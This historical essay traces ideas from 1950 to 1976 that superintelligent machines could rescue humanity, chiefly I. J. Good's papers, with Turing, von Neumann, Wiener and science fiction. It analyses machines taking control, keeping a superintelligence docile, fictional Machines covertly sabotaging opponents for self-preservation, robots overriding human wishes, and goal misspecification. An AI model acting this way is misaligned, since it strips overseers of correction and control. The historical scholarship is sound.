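# Antecedents of the idea that superintelligent machines could save humanity, 1965–2000

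## The claim, its terms and its background before 1959

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far above the best humans in nearly every field. Good's opening sentence is an early and blunt form of the claim that superintelligent machines would save humanity from dangers or evils it cannot handle alone, here called the rescue claim. Over the next 35 years, other writers made the claim in quite different forms, most of which met objections.

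It is a strange opening because Good presents the machine as a condition of survival and then mostly drops the subject. His second sentence turns to the human brain. He spends about twenty pages on "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that might store memories and meanings, and only about four on the machine and its value. Those four also cover chess programs and miniature radio transmitters. Good writes there that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he does not name the danger that makes it necessary. Gizmodo pointed out that books and essays quoting the paper almost always leave out the opening line and instead give the passage on the "intelligence explosion", the runaway process Good expected once machines design better machines, which design better ones still.

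### Five ways a machine might save people

People who claim that a superintelligent machine could save humanity disagree about what it would do, and its role determines who would benefit. Most proposals give the machine one of five roles.

| Role | What the machine does | Whom it saves | From what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Solves problems and gives people the answers | Those who can act on the advice, and the public they act for | Problems too hard for human minds |
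| Provider | Supplies wealth, cures and labour | People at large | Disease, want and toil |
| Ruler | Governs | People at large, willing or not | One another, above all in war |
| Successor | Carries human culture on | The culture, though perhaps no living person | Extinction |
| Merger | Joins with human beings | The individuals who join | Falling behind the machines and, in later versions, death |

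In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described machines as advisers that could make useful political and economic suggestions. On the same page he also described them as providers, with the main machines designing cheap robots that take their orders from people, and medicine advancing so fast that disease disappears. He expected overpopulation and unemployment to follow, and he thought the machines would need to give good advice to make up for the problems their existence had created.

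In *I, Robot*, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1950) imagined computers as rulers that manage the economy of the whole Earth, so nobody can start a serious war. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec made a case for machines as successors. He argued that sooner or later a virus deadly to humans will evolve or a major asteroid will hit the Earth, and that a culture that has grown fast enough, with intelligent machines in it, has some chance of surviving such events. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), reprints the passage in a timeline of early arguments.

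Good's 1965 paper contains a modest early example of the merger. Until superintelligence arrives, he wrote, people and machines working in very close partnership would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats, as when a chess player supplies the imagination and leaves routine calculation to a computer. This partnership offered little in the way of salvation compared with what later authors promised when they imagined moving a person's mind into the machine.

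The meaning of "humanity" depends on the machine's role. An adviser or provider fulfils its role only if people are alive to benefit, whereas a successor could do so after the last human being had died. An author who has successors in mind may still call that outcome survival. The roles also overlap in practice, since a machine whose advice nobody can safely refuse is close to being a ruler.

### Code-breakers, bombs and programs that learned

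Good came to machine intelligence through war work. According to organism.earth's *Irving John Good*, a short biography, he joined Britain's code-breaking effort during the Second World War. Its centre was Bletchley Park, where the staff used electromechanical machines against the German Enigma cipher and, from 1944, the electronic Colossus against enciphered teleprinter traffic. They saw machines quickly do work that would otherwise have taken many clever people. Max Newman, the mathematician whose section used Colossus, suggested in 1946 that a mathematician might treat an electronic computer as "rough paper", a remark Good quotes from a private communication.

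The atomic bomb came out of the same war, and some of the people who built it, including the mathematician John von Neumann, also built computers. Von Neumann worked out the mathematical models behind the explosive lenses of the implosion bomb, according to the encyclopedia article *John von Neumann*, and later served on the General Advisory Committee of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949, and within a few years both countries had tested thermonuclear weapons. The rescue claim needs a danger that people cannot handle alone. The Cold War was a plausible one, since each government had reasons not to disarm first.

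In 1962 Good suggested, half-jokingly, that if America and Russia built the first two superintelligent machines, the machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to join into one. He called this a possible route to world government. His 1965 paper grew partly out of a talk he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Any link between the crisis and the paper's first sentence is a guess, because he doesn't mention nuclear weapons in his pages on the machine's value.

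Meanwhile, computers had begun to do things that looked a little like thinking. Good recalled that people at early symposia often said a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. By 1962 he thought this saying was becoming less convincing. Arthur Samuel at IBM had written a program that played draughts and improved with practice, and other programs could prove elementary theorems. Good's favourite example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual schoolroom proof draws a line down from the top and compares the two halves. The machine proof adds no line and instead compares the triangle AOB, with its top at O, with the same triangle read backwards, BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is common to both, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal.

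Good thought some of these proofs were better than the ones the programmers would have found, though he conceded that programs had so far produced little really original thought. A neat proof about triangles was still very far from a machine that could outthink everybody, but the programs weakened one reason for calling such a machine impossible.

### Turing and von Neumann

Alan Turing, who had worked on Enigma at Bletchley Park, had already gone further in public. He gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme on which Newman was a regular panellist. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said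 (reprinted by lukeprog), comparing the prospect to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Turing predicts in this passage that machines will be in charge, but he does not say that they would rescue humanity or whether people would be better or worse off. He also does not explain in any detail how the machines would get so far ahead.

Von Neumann had come closer to a mechanism, starting from a puzzle about construction. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to carry out that description. So one expects the product to be simpler than its maker, as the parts a machine tool cuts are simpler than the tool. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complicated organisms from much simpler ones.

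Von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* showed on paper how a machine could reproduce itself. The machine operates in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers. Automaton A can build whatever a coded instruction describes, and automaton B can copy any instruction. A control unit, C, first makes A build the machine described, then makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the combination A + B + C is given an instruction that describes A + B + C itself, it builds another of its own kind, complete with the instruction, and the new machine can repeat the process. If the instruction also describes another machine, F, every generation builds an F as well.

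A year later, in lectures at the University of Illinois, von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical size can make only things simpler than themselves, but that above it construction "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He thought the critical number of elementary parts was probably in the millions, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also warned that the idea would stay vague until somebody defined complication correctly.

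In the same lectures, von Neumann estimated how far real machines fell short of the human brain. He put the brain at ten billion neurons and the ENIAC, the largest computer then in existence, at about 20,000 vacuum tubes. Taking the brain to have roughly a million times as many components, each about 5,000 times slower, he calculated that it had an overall advantage of a factor of about 200. He thought this understated the brain's advantage, because what a system can do grows faster than its number of parts. Still, engineers might hope to close a gap of 200, and a person who took the figure at face value could easily have become too hopeful.

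Lukeprog judges that von Neumann "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That seems fair, but his 1948 construction lacks one step. To build a more complicated machine, it needs a longer instruction, which must come either from somebody or from random changes, like mutations in evolution. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, interprets him as looking for the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection becomes possible, and as considering self-copying by itself trivial. Good supplied the missing step by pointing out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could write the better instruction on its own.

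### Both sides in fiction

Novelists and satirists had long written about whether intelligent machines would benefit people, a question Turing did not address. Samuel Butler argued both sides in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. He wrote that machines were evolving into our successors and that people would probably be better off as their domestic animals, under a "beneficent rule", than they were at the time, but he then called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He expected the machines to be kind because they needed people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. He noted that this would hold only until they had reproductive organs of their own, which von Neumann's automaton has, at least on paper.

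Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" appeared in July 1947, less than two years after Hiroshima. Wikipedia's *With Folded Hands* quotes his worry that inventions made "with the best intentions" might prove disastrous in the long run. His robots do every job perfectly under the slogan "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm". According to Tangent Online's review *Dimension X*, they take the slogan so seriously that people lose all choice in anything the robots consider bad for them, and the robots lobotomise those who resist. The robots are as competent and as obedient to their stated purpose as advocates of such machines could ask. The harm comes from the purpose itself, which includes keeping people safe but not respecting their wishes.

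In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, the Machines officially only advise people, but they have been ruling them for some time without their noticing. The Machines have ended shortages, famine and unemployment, as Deseret News (2026) summarises the plot, and one administrator calls the Machine "only a tool after all". When small faults appear in the economy, the world's Co-ordinator suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the advice, and he proposes to outlaw them. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that nobody can disobey the Machines in the way he thinks. According to the plot summary in LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict*, the Machines have been quietly disrupting the people and companies that threaten them, because their own destruction would harm humanity. Calvin thinks this may be for the best, since people were always at the mercy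 of economic and social forces, and the Machines at least understand those forces.

These three were not quite typical. The mathematician Marcia Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, surveyed some two dozen stories about computers and found that most of them made people responsible for creativity and decisions. When a story includes a rescuing machine, the author may treat it as a delusion. In one, the people of a planet search for a computer left over from a war, hoping for "a machine god" that will take on all their troubles, and a young man sent to Earth to study computers learns that they cannot do this. Ascher also quotes a newspaper editorial that reassured its readers about domination by computers, saying that "one can always pull out the plug".

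Good took the fiction more seriously than the editorial writer did. After describing the intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper, he called it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

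## I. J. Good's case for an ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1965

Good himself had touched on the point as early as 1951. In a review of the physicist Douglas Hartree's book on calculating machines, published in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) wrote that a nearly human or perhaps superhuman machine "could become a modern oracle". He guessed that a machine would change from a man's intellectual inferior to his superior at about the point where it could do its own programming. He did not pursue the idea because he thought such speculation was out of keeping with a matter-of-fact book. He cited the review in both 1962 and 1965 when he discussed the intelligence explosion, so he evidently regarded it as an early version of the idea.

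### The lecture at IBM

On 17 December 1958, Good gave a lecture to IBM researchers at Yorktown Heights, New York, which IBM printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He spent sixteen pages of the printed version on brains and artificial neurons, and turned only on the last page of text to what would happen if somebody built a really good machine.

IBM had wanted Good's opinion of the Perceptron, a learning device invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good later told the statistician David Banks, in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that he had made the first evaluation of it. A Perceptron has a mosaic of sensory points, each on or off, with random connections to a layer of association units, which drive response units. If x active points excite an association unit and y active points inhibit it, the unit puts out (x − y)v, where v is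 its "value". The experimenter rewards a good response by raising v in the units that produced it, and doesn't have to define a square or a circle for the machine.

Good was not very impressed with Rosenblatt's results so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good listed the choice of a good name first among his main contributions. Good liked the aim, though, and his own definition of learning went further. He held that an organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it uses experience to improve the procedure. Its method of improvement is also a procedure that it can improve, and so on upwards. Good added that an automaton could reward itself, without a teacher, if it could recognise when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences.

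On the last page, Good applied much the same idea to whole machines. Once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of, say, $100 million, they could have it design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur then. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good wrote that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

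Good says nothing more about safety in the lecture. His advice is sensible and puts the responsibility on the designers, but he gives no method for following it. The advice looks harder to follow if engineers copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, which he points out near the beginning might be possible. It isn't clear how they would give an aim to a mind built that way.

Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would be of little real use until it approached a critical size, so people would go very quickly from having no good machine to having a large number of excellent ones. He therefore valued the more ordinary work of simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. At this stage he did not claim that anybody needed the machine to survive.

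### An oracle for the United Nations

The 1962 essay is more cheerful and does not mention extermination. Good begins by noting that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that its ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. He concludes that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

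The time evolution took to produce something is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. In 1962 computers already did arithmetic far faster than any person, but none could navigate as well as a lizard. Good's comparison is more persuasive as a point about differences in intelligence. Newton probably differs from an ordinary person much less than either differs from a lizard, so engineers who had built a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person might soon build a more intelligent one.

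An "explosive development in science" would follow, which Good defined in a note as progress far faster than any science had made before. He then considered the objection that nobody can motivate a machine properly, because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. The missile example is a fair answer to the objection as stated, but it does not help much with choosing the motive, since a missile will pursue whatever its sensors are tracking, including the wrong aircraft.

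Good wanted well-motivated machines to give political and economic advice that would make up for the problems they had caused. If the advice was sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", people would at last have "an effective deus ex machina". The phrase refers to the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve the plot. Good was joking about the boxes, but a machine that advises people can save them only if they take its advice.

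Good wanted there eventually to be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He thought they could combine easily. Human committees are slowed by having to communicate by speech, but machines could exchange information so quickly that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. This reasoning underlies his summit conference, at which the American and Russian machines "will presumably decide" to connect themselves.

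The word "presumably" hides a large gap in Good's argument. Two governments that distrusted each other would probably give their machines opposed aims, and a faster connection between the machines would not reconcile those aims. Good also has the machines themselves decide to merge, which would already be acting more like rulers than advisers, and he does not explain why either government would allow it or how the United Nations would gain control of the result.

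### The 1965 argument in five steps

Good completed a first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The argument for the intelligence explosion takes up one short paragraph. Set out in order, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
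3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument looks easy largely because of Good's definition. He requires the machine to be better than any human being at every intellectual activity, including design, so it is a better designer by definition. He needed a separate argument to show that anybody could build such a machine.

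Good was replying to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build a superintelligent machine for twice the cost. He thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion and so did not realize what the extra money would buy.

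Good did not derive the factor of two. In 1962 he had expected to get from a baby to Newton for a small percentage more, so his estimate had risen, though it now covered a bigger step. He expected the later steps to be easier because he thought a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development. He inferred that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

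Some of Good's other figures suggest that a larger machine would not automatically be more intelligent. He had told his audience at IBM that a chimpanzee has almost as many neurons in its cortex as a human being. In 1965 he cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If neuron counts don't track intelligence very closely, spending twice as much on twice the neurons might not achieve much. Good knew that design mattered too, and guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be as educable as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. The price would then depend on the quality of the design, which nobody knew.

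Good also addressed a problem from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He proposed letting the machine improve itself gradually "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This gives a selfish machine a reason to cooperate, but it also means that a selfish machine keeps gaining equipment.

### What the machine would be worth

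Because the machine would be very expensive, Good tried to estimate its value. He measured it against the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world another economist, C. F. Carter, had put at no less than £100,000 million. Good reasoned that a superintelligent machine must by definition be worth far more than Keynes. Since it would also give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a "megakeynes", a million times Carter's figure, or £100,000 million million.

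Good supposed that simulating all of a man's neurons might cost $100 billion, at $10 for each artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", which is £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. This was about 0.3 per cent of the estimated cost. He wrote that even this sum might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

The sums are partly a joke, but Good seriously advocated deciding by expected value, which means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on that basis the money would be well spent even if the chance of success were only slightly better than one in a billion. The same reasoning could justify almost any project with a large enough possible benefit.

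Good says the machine's value is enormous but adds in passing that "the sign is uncertain", so it could be an enormous loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bad machine would do as much harm as a good one would do good. If the chance of a good one is 51 per cent, the expected value of building it is 2 per cent of a megakeynes, or 20,000 keynes. If the chance is 49 per cent, the expected loss is just as large. The price of the neurons hardly matters by comparison. The decision depends on the probability that the machine turns out well, which Good does not estimate.

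Good openly acknowledged that the human race might become redundant. He also thought a machine might be able to feel pain, especially if it contained chemical neurons, and he raised the problem of whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete. He thought such machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved", and said these matters seemed to him very real and urgent.

### Why Good expected a machine like a brain

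Most of the 1965 paper is about cell assemblies, an idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that each thought corresponds to a large number of neurons that keep one another active. In Good's version, an assembly lasts about half a second and often represents a word or familiar phrase. While active, it largely suppresses rival assemblies in the cortex.

If only one assembly can dominate at a time, something else must preserve a trace of earlier activity. Good modified the theory by adding the "subassembly", a smaller group of neurons more densely connected to one another. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies keep firing, typically for about ten seconds. These subassemblies, the present assembly and sensory input all help determine which assembly becomes active next. Two ideas are associated largely because their assemblies share subassemblies.

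Good illustrated this with A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose Aitken has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The last digit he spoke cannot determine the next, because a 6, for example, is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six are always enough, as when 415926 is followed by 5. After he recites a digit, its subassemblies become inactive one after another, so the ones still active indicate which digits he has just recited and how long ago. Together they can activate the assembly for the next digit.

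The theory also has to explain why activity doesn't keep spreading until a single assembly fills the cortex. Good proposed that a central region of the brain inhibits activity when there is too much of it and stimulates it when there is too little.

On this account, recall is a search through a huge number of associations. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, each with its own strength of association. A conventional computer would have to keep lists of associated words and compare them, which is slow. The brain recalls words quickly, even though Good expected computers to pulse about a million times faster than neurons. He inferred that the brain must search many memories at once.

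Good found some support in the statistics of language. According to the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, the effort of recalling a word grows roughly with the logarithm of its frequency rank. The thousandth most common word would take about three times as much effort to recall as the tenth. If the brain searched its vocabulary one word at a time, the thousandth word would take a hundred times as much effort as the tenth.

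Good expected the first superintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, probably in a vast artificial neural network alongside an ordinary computer. To save wiring, he suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would communicate by sharing a frequency, and the machine would learn by sharpening the tuning. He was not certain about any of this. Electronic parts are more reliable than neurons, so a machine might need far fewer operations than a brain performs.

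The explosion argument applies to a superintelligent machine of any design, so it does not depend on the subassembly theory. The theory matters more for how well the builders would understand their machine. Good thought they would not need to know in detail how words have meanings, because a network with the right parameters would largely handle this itself, and they could then teach the machine by reward and punishment, like a child. He had already suggested, in a note to the 1962 essay, that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decisions. The designers of such a machine could not expect to check its intentions by reading its program.

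### Whether each improvement leads to a bigger one

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. Even if every machine designs a better one, the improvements need not keep up their pace. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and each later machine scores 50% higher than its designer, the next two score 150 and 225, and the tenth successor scores nearly 5,800. But if the first improvement is worth 50 points, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on, each machine is still better than the last, as Good requires, and none reaches 200.

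Good gives no reason to expect the first pattern. A cleverer designer may also face harder problems, because the easy improvements have already been made. Each new design also takes time, since it has to be tested and may need new components and factories. Good expected experiments with neural networks to be "laborious and expensive", and warned that without better theory the number of them might be prohibitive. A superintelligent machine could presumably supply the theory, but it could not necessarily make the experiments run faster.

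Later writers have treated this as an open question. Yudkowsky quotes Good's paragraph at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, then asks how much extra intelligence a mind gains by investing its intelligence in improving itself, which he calls an open problem. In the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson begins with an imaginary company whose tools all help to improve one another, and asks whether an investor should fund it. People have long used tools to make better tools, so mutual improvement alone cannot be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

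A further difficulty is that Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", meaning one person at a time, but no single person designs a large computer. A machine that could outthink every individual engineer might still be worse at designing computers than several thousand engineers with their suppliers and laboratories. Good partly answered this in 1962, when he observed that machines could work together more closely than a committee. Enough copies of the machine might overtake the whole industry, but the intelligence explosion could not begin until someone had paid for them.

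Good was also more candid about possible limits in the 1962 essay. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and similar work. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier belief that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become unbalanced, as a business or a country can grow too large to organise, but he thought there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer. He considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he thought the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to remove it.

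One of the book's editors added a note in square brackets at the end of the essay. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make much progress with them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection does not depend on it. Good's intelligence explosion requires that designing intelligent machines is not one of these problems.

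None of this makes an intelligence explosion impossible, or even unlikely. Even the pattern of shrinking improvements would end with a machine nearly twice as intelligent as the first, which was already far above human level. That might well satisfy Good's modest 1962 definition of "explosive". The argument supports the claim that machines could go well beyond human ability once they could design their successors, but it doesn't justify the word "unquestionably".

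### A machine docile enough to explain its own control

Good asks only that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso takes up less than a line, and he does not return to it. The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, takes it to mean that Good doubted people would know how to control the machine, so it would have to tell them. That is the natural reading, since people who could work out the method for themselves would have no reason to ask.

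A machine that answers such a question truthfully is already doing what people want, so Good's proviso assumes much of what the answer is supposed to provide. It is not completely circular, because a machine might cooperate when first switched on without being certain to keep cooperating, and people could use this early period to ask how to make the cooperation last. But they would still need some other way to make the machine docile at first, and Good does not give one. His method of teaching by reward and punishment would presumably be part of it, although rewarding a machine for agreeable answers might only make it good at giving them.

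People would also have to judge whether the answer was right, even though the machine that produced it would surpass them in every intellectual activity, including persuasion. They might be unable to follow a correct method because it was too complicated, or might be convinced by a false one.

The method of control would also have to work on the machine's successors. Good expected superintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If he could not guess those principles, he had little reason to expect a method suited to the first machine to work on the tenth. The same applies to a single machine that improves itself until it is unrecognizable. The time people would have to ask their question depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion, and in 1959 Good had expected the transition to be very short.

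His 1959 advice was better in one respect, because designers would have to give the machines the aim of serving human beings beforehand, while they were still in control. The 1965 proviso left the solution to the machine itself. In the paper's conclusions, Good repeats that the machine will be the last invention that man need make, but omits the proviso.

### The missing danger

The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but its conclusions do not include this claim. The closest the paper comes to arguing for it is a remark, in the passage about Keynes, that the machine will give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. This does not show that survival depends on the machine, since there could be other ways to survive.

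To show that survival depends on the machine, Good would have had to identify a danger that was likely to destroy humanity and that people could not deal with themselves. He would also have had to show that the machine could remove this danger without bringing a greater one. He writes only that the machines might be able to solve the problems created by "microbes and men", as well as those the machines create. Three years earlier he had suggested that the specially bred geniuses could also produce explosive progress, so by his own account the machine was not obviously the only hope.

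Good's call for "early" construction also needs a reason. Haste would make sense if some catastrophe was approaching, because a machine that arrived after it would be no use. But haste also leaves less time to work out how to keep the machine docile, and in 1959 Good had wanted to give people longer to adapt. The two positions are compatible if work starts early and then proceeds slowly. Good does not discuss the trade-off.

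Barrat draws on Good's life and times to identify the danger that the paper leaves unnamed. In his account, Good believed that problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war had become so complex that only the better thinking of superintelligent machines could save people. Barrat also connects the paper with Bletchley Park. Machines had helped to defeat a mortal threat in the 1940s, so perhaps a more intelligent machine could do the same in the 1960s.

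The paper does not make this argument, though the explanation is attractive and may be right. Barrat says that he drew the connection with Good's war work himself, and he admits that Bletchley Park did not lead directly to the intelligence explosion. Some of his chronology is also doubtful. His list of the troubles that may have influenced Good includes President Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, seven months after Good had finished the first draft. He also dates the idea of an explosion to the early 1960s, but Good had presented it at IBM in 1958, before the Cuban missile crisis and most of the other events on the list.

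Good's recollections support parts of the story. He told Banks that he and Turing had discussed the possibility of machine intelligence at Bletchley Park. He also said he later joined GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, partly because the Cold War was intensifying and he thought he could do more good in government service. From 1962 he worked in the United States at the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose typist he thanks in the paper. Given this career, he had surely thought about nuclear war.

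Good told Banks, however, that the Perceptron and Hebb's book had "provoked" him to write the paper, and he mentioned neither the war nor the bomb. That accounts well for the paper's long discussion of neurons, but not for its first sentence. Good took that sentence back in a biographical note of 1998. He described it there as his words "during the Cold War", but did not say what he had thought the machine would save people from.

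## Objections by Wiener and Weizenbaum, 1960 to 1976

Good gave less than a line to keeping his machine under control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already published a detailed argument that people could lose control of machines far less capable than Good's. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection, that people should not give machines certain tasks even if the machines could do them.

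The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anybody could build such machines. He argued in a 1965 report and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that researchers wrongly assumed they could break the world down into separate facts and rules. He thought human understanding depends on a body, on purposes and on a sense of the situation that nobody can write out as a list. He took the field's slow progress as a sign of a barrier, while its supporters thought it was normal for a hard problem. The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert wrote a hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. If Dreyfus was right, no machine could fill any of the five rescuing roles, and nobody had to fear a superintelligence either. But he aimed his argument mainly at programs that work through explicit rules, so it applies less directly to Good, who expected an artificial neural network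 that people would teach like a child.

### Wiener on machines that learn

Wiener gave his argument as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by entirely rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People inferred from this belief that they could always step in and correct a machine, and so they laughed at Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control.

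Wiener's main evidence was Arthur Samuel's draughts program. A simple program of this kind scores each legal move by adding up measures such as command of the board, mobility and pieces won, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to favour whatever tended to occur in the games it won. *God and Golem, Inc.* (Wiener, 1964), a short book that grew out of later lectures, gives the example of weights for command, mobility and pieces that might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4.

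A small change in the weights can alter the play. Suppose one move gains two units of command, while another gains one unit of command, two of mobility and one piece. If command, mobility and pieces are weighted 9:4:4, the moves score 18 and 21, so the program plays the second. If they are weighted 10:3:2, the moves score 20 and 18, so it plays the first. The programmer wrote the rule for adjusting the weights but chose neither the new weights nor the new move.

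Wiener reported that draughts programs like Arthur Samuel's could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He concluded that the programs had escaped their makers' completely effective control. But Wiener wrote in 1964 that Samuel was no expert at draughts and could beat his program again after a little more study, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* judges that the program was never as good as its publicity claimed. Wiener's argument required only that the program had beaten Samuel at some point, since Samuel should have had no trouble defeating it if he had foreseen everything it would learn to do.

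Wiener conceded that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but warned that they might not do so until long after it had finished its task. He compared them to a driver who sees the wall too late to stop the car.

An off switch does not solve this problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this difficulty to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles may be sound but he falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can stop the machines whenever he likes, but he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped them six months earlier. The newspaper editorial that reassured readers that "one can always pull out the plug" had missed this difficulty.

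### The monkey's paw and the war game

Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" to explain why it might be disastrous for a machine to do exactly what its owner told it to do, as the bottle factory does. In the story, an old couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. A man then arrives from the factory where their son works and tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is giving them £200. They wish for their son to come back, but when something knocks at the door in the night, they use their last wish to make it go away.

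Wiener thought that magic in such stories is dangerous because it grants wishes literally, and what people ask for may be neither what they intend nor what they should have asked for. He expected the same of learning machines, and warned people to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they actually wanted. Vague wishes usually do little harm because people watch the results and change course. They can't correct a machine in time if it acts too fast, or if they can't inspect its work until the end.

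Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. A learning machine needs experience, but enough nuclear wars to train one would probably wipe out humanity. Its programmers would therefore have to train it on war games, which have rules for deciding who has won. If these rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may, without malfunctioning or disobeying anyone, find a policy that wins under the rules but destroys the country.

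Officers already trained on war games, but Wiener did not trust the people who would write the rules for a machine. Nobody was an expert in a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, because none had been fought, and estimates of the hunger, disease and collapse that would follow were guesses. He pointed out that those who guessed low could pose as patriots, and that generals and missile companies had an interest in believing that such a war made sense. Wiener expected that they would tell the machine to win without specifying that their country should survive.

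In 1964 Wiener wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia, the United States, or both were toying with the idea of letting learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He offered no evidence for this suspicion. The example still matters to the claim that superintelligent machines could save humanity, because nuclear war is the danger Good most likely had in mind. On Wiener's account, a machine that a government built to protect itself from such a war might start one.

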